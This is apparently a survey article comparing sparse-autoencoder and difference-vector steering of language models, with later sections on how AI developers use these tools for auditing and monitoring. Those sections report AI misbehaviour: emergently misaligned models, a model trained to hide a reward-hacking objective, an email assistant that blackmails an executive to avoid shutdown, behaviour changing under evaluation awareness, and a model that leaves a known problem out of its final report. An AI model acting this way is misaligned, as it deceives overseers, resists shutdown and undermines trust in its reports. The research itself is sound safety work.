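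The study describes directions built in SAE space as more disentangled and controllable than those built from raw activations. But the edit doesn't select among SAE features, so its direction differs from the raw one only by the SAE's error term. The study did not test steering with the raw vector, so it doesn't show whether leaving out that term helps.

Its main test compared SAEs trained on all 21 languages with otherwise identical SAEs trained only on English, and with the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. The prompt asked the model to translate an English sentence into one language, and steering had to switch the output to a different target language. At layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B, the output was in the target language 54% of the time with the multilingual SAE, 52% with the English-only SAE and 45% with Gemma Scope. Scores for preserving the meaning were 73.6, 73.2 and 61.8, respectively.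 At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output was in the target language slightly more often with the English-only SAE than with the multilingual one (61% against 57%), but the translations were slightly worse. With Llama Scope, the output was almost never in the target language.

These results are held-out, since the vectors came from one part of the dataset and the test sentences from another, and the researchers fixed one gain per model before the final evaluation. But every SAE for a given model had the same gain, so an SAE could score badly because its vectors were the wrong length for that gain. This may partly explain Llama Scope's failure. Apart from vector length, the identity implies that SAEs at the same layer differ here only in how much of the contrast between languages ends up in their errors.

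### Ten latents and a choice of tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, rank latents by how much more active each is on examples of the target behaviour than on neutral text, and keep only the top ten. They add up the decoder directions of these ten with equal weights and scale the sum to length 1 to get the steering direction.

They expected such a direction to affect unrelated properties less than a raw difference vector would, but didn't test this. All the steering methods in their experiments use the same ten-latent direction and differ only in which tokens they steer. One method steers the tokens whose activations have the smallest dot product with the desired direction. Another also factors in recent tokens, so it steers more after a long stretch of off-target text than after a short one.

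Choosing tokens this way worked well. In Gemma 2 2B, steering every token away from toxicity raised the perplexity of answers to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random half of the tokens raised it to 30.2, and steering the least aligned half raised it to 24.5. For fear and sadness, the method with memory achieved about 90% of the full effect by steering half of the tokens.

Eshraghi and colleagues used 200 examples per side to build each direction, a separate 100 to set the steering strength and thresholds, and another 300 to measure the change in behaviour. The gains come from choosing which tokens to steer, and the separate test examples rule out tuning on the test set as their source. The SAE isn't needed while the model runs, because deciding whether to steer at a token takes one dot product with a fixed vector. The same rule could be applied to a raw difference vector,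 and would partly address the complaint that such a vector pushes every activation equally.

### Choosing a direction by its predicted effects

Ranking latents by their differences ignores what else an edit will change. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, start from the effects instead. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), uses a linear model that predicts how steering with a vector x will change the SAE's latents:

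ŷ = xM + b

Each column of the matrix M belongs to one latent and gives the direction that raises it most per unit of steering, according to the model. The vector b holds the changes that the model predicts regardless of direction. To raise latent j, SAE-TS takes column m_j and subtracts a correction for those general changes, with both scaled to length 1:

s = m_j/‖m_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

Across nine goals, such as writing about weddings or London, SAE-TS had an average steering score of 0.36. A more obvious approach, which uses the pseudoinverse of M to solve for the vector whose predicted effects best match the desired ones, averaged only 0.12. A likely reason is that inverting M magnifies errors in its smallest components, where the estimates are least reliable.

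Chalnev and colleagues report that SAE-TS combines a strong effect with coherent text better than CAA, the usual difference vector. However, each method's score on each of the nine goals is the maximum across its settings, with the best setting picked on the same texts used for scoring. This favours a method whose results vary more between settings, and it doesn't show how well a setting chosen in advance would do.

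SAE-TS needs someone to pick a target latent, whereas Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA), introduced by Soo and colleagues in 2025, gets its target from examples. FGAA computes the difference of average codes, keeps a limited set of latents, and uses an effect model like the one in SAE-TS to find a vector that should produce that pattern. Soo and colleagues reported that FGAA outperformed both CAA and SAE-TS on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. FGAA differs from CAA both in how it chooses latents and in how it turns them into a vector, so its gain over CAA could come from either change or both.

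Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, predicts the effects from the SAE's own weights. The method records how often each latent is active on the target examples and on the starting examples, then measures the gap between the two rates with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For rates p and q this is

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. It measures how much we learn about which set an example came from by checking whether the latent is active. Rates of 0.5 and 0.1 give about 0.15 bits, and equal rates give zero.

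The aim is to minimize the sum of these divergences. To predict how an edit would change the rates, Morise decodes it into activation space and passes it through the encoder's weights. The algorithm then adds latents one at a time, each time choosing the one predicted to reduce the sum the most. A latent can therefore be useful because of how its direction moves other latents, even if its own rate is similar in both sets. A limit on the predicted departure from general text excludes latents that would need an extreme push.

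The main test asked a model for a question about a topic, and steering had to determine the type of question, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. Morise compared the method with a technique from Zhao and colleagues (2025), which multiplies the values of selected latents by m and then recomputes the difference vector. Because that technique adds the reconstruction errors back, its vector before scaling to length 1 is

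v + (m − 1) Σ_selected (z̄₊ − z̄₋)_i d_i

With m = 1 this is the raw difference vector, so the technique amplifies the chosen latents without removing anything. Morise did not test a raw difference vector, and this technique is the closest thing to one in the experiment.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the two methods performed almost equally, producing the intended type of question 86.5% and 85.8% of the time on average. At layer 31 the new method scored 94.6% and the other 88.4%, but about three-quarters of that gap came from questions about scope. Asking for the type of question in the prompt produced it 82.0% of the time. The test topics were not used to build the vectors, but the figure reported for each type of question is the best from 17 gains, counting only those that kept the text fluent and well formed. For the new method, the best result was also chosen from two values of its limit.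 Morise describes no separate data for choosing these settings, so the small gap at layer 20 is weak evidence for the new method.

A second experiment, on requests designed to get past a model's safety training, used ten latents and the same gain for every steering method. A simpler version of the divergence rule had the best overall safety scores. Only four of its ten latents were clearly related to safety or refusal. The other six tended to activate on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". A researcher pruning a difference vector by its latents' labels would probably have removed those six.

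## Do sparse autoencoders steer better than difference vectors?

Studies have not yet settled whether SAEs steer better than difference vectors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested every method with the same concepts, instructions and judge. SAEs did worse than difference vectors, and both did much worse than asking the model for the concept in a prompt.

### How AxBench scores steering

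For AxBench, Wu and colleagues took concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope SAE latents, with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees". Every concept therefore comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it, and the basic SAE method steers with that latent. Methods that need examples get 144 responses per concept, half of which contain the concept.

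The test for each concept works as follows.

1. Draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests to a chatbot.
2. Have the model answer each one while steering it towards the concept, at several strengths.
3. Have GPT-4o mini rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F).
4. Combine the three ratings into their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).
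5. Pick the strength that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

The harmonic mean of ratings 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions apple trees therefore scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

Under this rule, an answer scores either 0 or between 1 and 2, so if a method averages 0.2, at least 80% of its answers scored 0.

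### The steering results

Among the competing methods, LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices to modify the model's weights. LoReFT instead trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction per concept and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer. Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request.

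| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
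| SAE, labelled latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen from examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

(Prompting doesn't involve a layer. Its scores differ between columns of the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts.)

The difference vector scores higher than the SAE in every column, by a clear margin at the earlier layer of each model and a slight one at the later layer. But both methods usually fail. By the reasoning above, at most 24% of the answers steered with difference vectors scored above zero, and at most 17% of those steered with the labelled latents. Moving from the 2B model to the 9B model improved prompting a great deal but SAEs hardly at all.

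The SAE scores come from adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction. When Wu and colleagues clamped the latent instead, the average score fell to 0.088.

### The detection results

AxBench also tests how well each method recognises a concept in text. It reports AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the four layers:

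| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference vector | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE, latent chosen from examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| SAE, labelled latent | 0.695 |

The two SAE rows differ in how Wu and colleagues chose the latent for each concept. One uses the latent whose label had supplied the concept, and the other uses the latent that best detected the concept in the training examples. The second was usually a much better detector, so many of the labels are poor descriptions, or at least the SAE has other latents that fit them better. Yet the latents chosen for detection steered no better than the originals. The gap between detection and steering is even larger for the linear probe, which is among the best detectors but the worst method of steering in the table.

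On this evidence, Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs are not competitive at either task. Some of the setup favoured SAEs, because every concept came from an SAE latent, so each one already had a corresponding latent. But wrong labels counted against SAEs, because the benchmark then tested for one concept while the latent promoted another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge label quality as a limitation.

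### Starting from the latents that match

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal that replaced the automatic labels with better ones, their Stack Exchange tags, but kept AxBench's scoring and source of instructions. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32, and ran the following procedure on each of 11 forums, including cooking, law and sports.

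1. Score every latent on how well it predicts every tag.
2. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, whose scores are noisy.
3. Drop latents with an output score below 0.001, because turning them up barely promotes the words their directions favour.
4. Keep the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag.
5. Clamp each latent at 20 strengths from 100 to 575, and generate answers to 20 instructions at each strength.
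6. Choose the strength for that latent on some of the answers, score it on the rest, and repeat over different splits.

The matching score in the first step is a calibrated version of F1, a standard score for detectors:

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent flags, FP the number of untagged posts it flags, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is a constant, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. The result is the F1 the latent would get if one post in a thousand had the tag, which puts common and rare tags on the same scale. For tags more common than that, false positives count more heavily than they do in ordinary F1.

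Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so w is about 10. With a lax threshold, a latent flags 80 of the tagged posts and 20 others. With a strict threshold, it flags 60 tagged posts and two others. Ordinary F1 is higher for the lax threshold (0.80 against 0.74), but the calibrated score is much higher for the strict one (0.67 against 0.42). In practice, calibration favours latents that are active through much of a post when the post is mainly about the topic. It may not be essential, since ordinary F1 also seemed to work once tags with fewer than 50 posts were removed.

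On several forums, steering with the selected latents scored around 0.6, about as well as LoRA had for this model in AxBench and more than three times AxBench's SAE scores. Prompting still scored higher. It had also improved since AxBench, possibly because "baseball" is an easier request than a typical Neuronpedia label. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the remaining overall gap is largely because the steered text is less fluent and follows instructions less closely.

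Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure by hand on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but they saw similar results on layer 17 and the other four forums, which they had not used for tuning. The result has not carried over to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with the Llama Scope SAEs. This family of SAEs also did badly in the test of language control.

### Why the two studies disagree

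Several differences between the studies explain little of why their results differ. AxBench already chose the steering strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing it for each latent as a change. They clamp latents instead of adding a vector as AxBench does, but clamping had made AxBench's scores worse. Their SAEs are also much sparser, with about 10 latents active per token, but sparsity made little difference in their own comparison. Even the output-score filter brought only a modest gain.

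The remaining possible explanation for the improvement is the choice of latents and labels. Jørgensen and Hansen drew 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's, replicating the original result. The latents their procedure had selected steered better than these random ones, even when judged by their old Neuronpedia labels. So the improvement comes at least partly from picking latents that steer better, not only from easier labels.

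AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well a method can produce it. The rebuttal starts with all the latents and all the tags, and keeps the 50 pairs that fit best. Both results can be true of the same SAE. For example, an SAE might have 1,000 latents, of which 50 steer with a score of 0.6 and the other 950 with 0.14. A random sample would average about 0.16, roughly what AxBench found, while the latents chosen by a good selection procedure would average 0.6.

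This probably also explains why choosing latents by detection worked here and failed in AxBench. AxBench required a latent for each of its 500 concepts, even when the best candidate was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard a tag that no latent matched.

The difference matters a lot to users. Someone who wants to steer towards honesty, for example, faces the problem that AxBench tests. The rebuttal gives them a way to check whether the SAE has a latent that closely matches their examples. A close match is some reason for optimism, but the rebuttal doesn't help them steer if there isn't one.

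Jørgensen and Hansen did not test difference vectors. They claim in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they took the scores for LoRA and difference vectors from AxBench, which used different concepts and mostly longer labels. Prompting scored higher when the labels became simpler, and difference vectors might have too. It would be easy to run the missing comparison by building a difference vector from the posts with and without each selected tag and scoring it on the same instructions. Until somebody does, the rebuttal supports the claim that some SAE latents steer well, which AxBench's averages had made easy to doubt, but not the claim that they steer better than difference vectors for the same concepts.

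### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If the rebuttal worked because its latents matched their labels well, SAEs with more interpretable latents should generally steer better. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could predict the latents' activity from their labels, then measured the AxBench steering score of 100 latents.

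Kendall's τ between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.30. This statistic is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active latents, and was near zero or slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs across three models, so differences between the models may partly explain these results.

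Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity hardly affected steering, which they describe as contrary to Wang and colleagues' result. Both results could be true, because Wang and colleagues found that interpretability is a better predictor of steering among sparse SAEs, not that sparse SAEs steer better.

Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to choose latents. They turn up one latent and measure how much the model's confidence changes:

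C = −(1/k) Σ log p, summed over the k most likely next tokens

The method keeps latents that change C a lot in either direction, because these have a strong effect on the output. It needs no labels or list of expected words.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

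The scores in the first row are close to AxBench's SAE scores, although the SAEs are different. The paper claims an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the gains calculated from the table's averages are 41%, 37% and 13%. The larger figure may come from averaging percentages across individual SAEs. More seriously, Wang and colleagues sorted the latents into tiers by change in confidence, tested how well subsets steered, and kept the best subset for each SAE. Selecting on the outcome inflates the scores by an unknown amount.

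They also argue that interpretability stops mattering among the latents that steer best, because its correlation with the gain from selection was about −0.07. But that gain is a percentage improvement over the same SAE's starting score. An SAE that already steered well had less room to improve, so interpretable SAEs could still steer somewhat better after selection even with a correlation near zero.

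### How well can a single vector steer?

Difference vectors and SAEs score low on AxBench, but later results on the same benchmark make it unlikely that this is simply because adding one direction to the activations is too crude. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector per concept by gradient descent and added it at one layer, which is the same kind of edit that difference vectors and SAEs make.

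Their training method, RePS, uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It adjusts the vector w so that two things happen. When the model runs with a multiple of w added, the response with the concept should become more likely than the other. When the model runs with w's direction removed, the preference should reverse. The removal replaces each activation h with

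h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that points along w and leaves h alone if that part is negative.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Single vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
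| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Difference vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |

(The Gemma 3 tests used 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with the Gemma 2 columns.)

On Gemma 2, the RePS vector averages 0.72, three times the difference vector's score. Ordinary training, which only makes the desired responses more likely, achieves most of that improvement. The difference vector therefore scores poorly in AxBench mostly because of its direction, and the same is presumably true of SAE latents. Subtracting averages finds what distinguishes two sets of texts, which works well for detecting a concept but evidently doesn't find the direction that best produces it.

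This is some evidence against Braun's view that a constant shift is too simple for steering, at least when the goal is to bring up a topic. Averages could still hide many inputs on which the trained vector fails. Training also takes more compute than calculating a difference vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 runs per combination of method and objective to find good settings for the Gemma 2 models, and 168 for the larger models.

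### How far to trust the judge

All of these scores depend on a language model's ratings, and Jørgensen and Hansen found some clear mistakes in them. When a request was about a chicken, steering with a latent for "cavalry" made the model explain instead that "the horse is ready to eat" means the animal is hungry. A latent for "spain" produced code with a comment in Spanish. The language model that rated the answers gave both a 0 for the concept. With a 1 for the concept, the cavalry answer would have scored 1 overall instead of 0.

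The judge can also score outputs too highly. One instruction asked for names for a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school. The model, steered with a "dinosaur" latent, suggested names for a dinosaur channel. The judge still gave it full marks for following the instruction and an overall score of 1.5.

Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of Danish undergraduates rate some texts. The students tended to be more lenient than the judge on some scores, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another. If the judge's errors affect all methods equally, they make the scores less accurate without changing the ranking much. The gap between prompting and SAEs in AxBench is far too large to be caused by such errors, but the gap between difference vectors and SAEs at the later layers is only about 0.02 to 0.03 and could be.

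Even with a perfect judge, AxBench would mostly not measure finer control, because its ratings reflect severe damage but not subtler side effects. It also rewards putting a concept into an answer that doesn't need it. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model steered towards alcohol said "Bonsoir", added a warning about excessive drinking and scored 1.5.

### Is prompting a fair comparison?

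Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes steering less useful in production, but researchers can still use it to test whether a latent's label describes its effect.

Comparing steering with prompting is fair when the goal is to make a model talk about a topic such as baseball. Prompting works better, needs no access to the activations and improves as models get better at following instructions. But AxBench's task favours prompting, because every concept in the benchmark already has a description in words. Prompting is harder to use when a researcher has found an unexplained latent or wants to change a behaviour that the model won't change on request.

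The clearest case for editing activations is when users try to override the system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by requiring the model to avoid a concept and scoring the concept as 2 − C. When users' requests only called for the concept, a system prompt forbidding it worked better than a negative push along the RePS vector on every model. They then tried 20 stricter rules with users who told the model to ignore its system prompt. The prompt's score fell with model size, from 0.77 on Gemma 2 2B to 0.28 on Gemma 3 27B, presumably because larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The vector scored 0.73 on the largest model.

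The paper describes the vector as more robust than a system prompt on every model, but on both Gemma 2 models this is true only at the earlier of the two layers. At the later layer, the vector scored below a system prompt placed before the user's message. A system prompt placed after the user's message was much weaker against these direct attacks, but did about as well as the vector against long prompts full of examples of the rule being broken. Nobody ran the same attacks against an SAE latent or a plain difference vector. Both steer weakly in AxBench, so they may resist the attacks less well than a vector trained for the purpose.

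## What have AI developers used sparse autoencoders and difference vectors for?

In most published cases, AI developers have used SAEs and difference vectors to investigate models, and have steered models mainly to check what a direction does. Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, because outsiders can't read the activations of models such as GPT-4o or Claude.

### The persona latents behind emergent misalignment

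In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with other training data and looked for its cause inside the model (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In one case, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank.

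They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, a method known as model diffing:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and average each latent's value.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
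3. Steer the original model with each of these by adding a multiple of its decoder direction at every token. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Label those ten from the texts on which they are most active.

The first step subtracts one average code from another, as when decomposing a difference vector, but the averages come from two models instead of two sets of examples. Apart from the reconstruction error, this splits the average shift caused by fine-tuning into parts that researchers can test one at a time.

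The latent that steered most strongly was only tenth in the ranking by increase, so the steering test added information. In ordinary text, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that try to get past a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Adding the latent's direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

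Many of the other nine latents related to sarcasm. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. These different effects are some evidence that latents allow finer control, but each fine-tuned model had its own mix of misbehaviour, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. Strengthening an unpleasant character makes the model more likely to give bad advice, which the fine-tuning rewards, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

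The toxic persona latent could also be used to detect misaligned models. Its average value rose more in every misaligned model the researchers examined than in any aligned one. They had found the latent using some of the same models, so this separation may not hold for new ones. When they varied the share of bad examples in the training data, the latent rose substantially at 5%, whereas mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

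OpenAI's researchers see this as the basis for an early-warning system. The models trained on 5% bad data showed no misalignment in the tests, so the latent was responding to a problem in the data that had not yet changed the measured behaviour. A developer would still have to decide how large a rise in the latent's activation should stop a training run.

Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, without using the SAE, reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour was still above its original level after 180 training steps.

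Later work supports the idea of a persona that exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small subspace of a model's activations before anyone has made the model misaligned, and compares interventions on it with interventions on random subspaces of the same dimension. This control is important because many features overlap, so a push in an arbitrary direction can also change behaviour. The paper also cites Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction.

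Soligo and colleagues identified that direction by subtracting averages, without an SAE. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods. They acknowledge that their task was fairly easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will and were comparing two versions of a model separated by a short period of training.

### The auditing game

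Anthropic tested a harder case, in which investigators had to find a problem without knowing what it was. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model worked out what was wrong with it, according to the summary in *AuditBench* (2026).

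Marks and colleagues list SAEs among the successful techniques, along with attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. It is difficult to say how much the SAEs added. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) emphasises the training data, because the team without access to it failed. But that team also lacked the model's weights, so it could not have used an SAE either. A proper test of SAEs would give two groups of teams the same data and only one group an SAE.

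Testing on one hidden objective is also not enough to compare tools. *AuditBench* extends the approach to models with many different hidden behaviours, so researchers can measure whether a tool helps across several kinds of problem. It varies how strongly the models resist questioning, since a model that readily reveals its behaviour is easy to catch.

### Persona vectors

A researcher who can already name the trait of interest can use a difference vector instead of training an SAE and searching through its latents. Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, did this in 2025. They called their difference vectors persona vectors and tested them on open-weight Qwen and Llama models, not Anthropic's own.

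The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to compute a persona vector. An automated pipeline takes a description of a trait in ordinary language and produces contrasting examples. The persona vector is the difference vector between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. Automation removes much of the work of writing examples, but the vector can still mix the trait with other features.

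A developer can use the vector to monitor the trait over time, or to suppress it if fine-tuning accidentally introduces it. Later researchers built ten persona vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard personality model. According to the textbook, these can be combined to control several traits together.

Chen and colleagues also used SAEs to break persona vectors down into narrower components. The difference vector defines the trait, and the SAE helps to interpret it. But someone has to think of a trait before computing its vector, so a vector for sycophancy would not have led OpenAI's researchers to a sarcastic character.

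### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic used difference vectors to study whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in a way that affects what it does (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). The researchers began with a list of 171 emotion words, and difference vectors suited the question because they give one direction for each named concept. An SAE might have split "desperate" across several latents or had no latent for it.

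For each emotion, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions.

The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions in which those activations vary, enough to cover half of the variance. If u₁, u₂ and so on are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, the cleaned vector is

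v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …

This step can remove unwanted properties from a difference vector without an SAE. Nobody has to label the directions, but the method can only remove properties that vary in neutral text, and it also removes any part of the emotion that lies along the same directions. The main findings were similar without this step.

The researchers checked what the vectors respond to by using prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. They also used templates in which only a number changes, such as the dose of a painkiller the user has just taken. The readings changed with how dangerous the dose was, which suggests they depend on more than the words in the prompt.

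A second set of experiments tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. Claude chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

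They then steered at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the rest unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one would go from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlation measured without steering predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85). This result is more encouraging than what Guo and colleagues found for SAE latents, although it concerns one kind of choice. The steering may also have worked by making the description of an activity seem more pleasant.

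In another experiment, described by The Decoder (2026), an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible has a compromising secret. The model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the despair vector raised that rate, and strengthening the calm vector lowered it. Anthropic proposes monitoring for sudden rises in the activation of such vectors as a warning that the model may act harmfully.

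Independent researchers have questioned parts of this interpretation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the test for emotion concepts with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion in a text, including in texts on new topics. Removing every text that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one point. The other words in a text about a man facing arrest with no job and no wife make his desperation easy to recognise, even if the word "desperate" never appears.

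The study lacked Anthropic's original stories and did not test Claude. Its result weakens the argument that recognising emotions in stories requires an abstract concept of emotion. It has little bearing on the steering results, and vocabulary is a less convincing explanation for the results of the test with changing doses.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions the name "functional emotions". It accepts that the vectors affect Claude's output but finds no sign that they reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. The vectors can be useful for steering whether or not "emotion" is the right word for them.

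### What developers report about their current models

Anthropic's system cards, which describe its new models and its tests of them, show how the company has used these tools over the past year. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes sections on comparing internal representations at different stages of training and on suppressing representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be in a test. Such awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every behavioural evaluation.

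In February 2026, Anthropic listed SAE features among its practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6. The list also included attribution graphs, which trace how one part of a computation affects another, and activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations. Anthropic also repeated the experiment on evaluation awareness. According to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), suppressing the representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts.

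Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may be somewhat more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests, or its suspicion of being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. If the second explanation is right, the edit would have an important side effect, removing the model's ability to recognise misuse along with its awareness of being tested.

SAEs had a larger role in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and used gradients to find latents that had causal effects. These latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A companion page, *Section 4b*, describes a monitoring system that regularly sampled training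 transcripts and checked them using latents for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Anthropic also used emotion vectors on Mythos Preview and repeated the SAE monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7.

By July, Anthropic had switched to natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for this part of the investigation. The white-box section of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) relies on an NLA, as did the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An NLA translates the activation at each token into a short text description. A Claude-based investigator reads these descriptions next to the transcript and looks for places where they don't match the model's stated reasoning.

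In one transcript, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It said in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap, but its final report didn't mention the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA's descriptions included "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's output referred to a grader.

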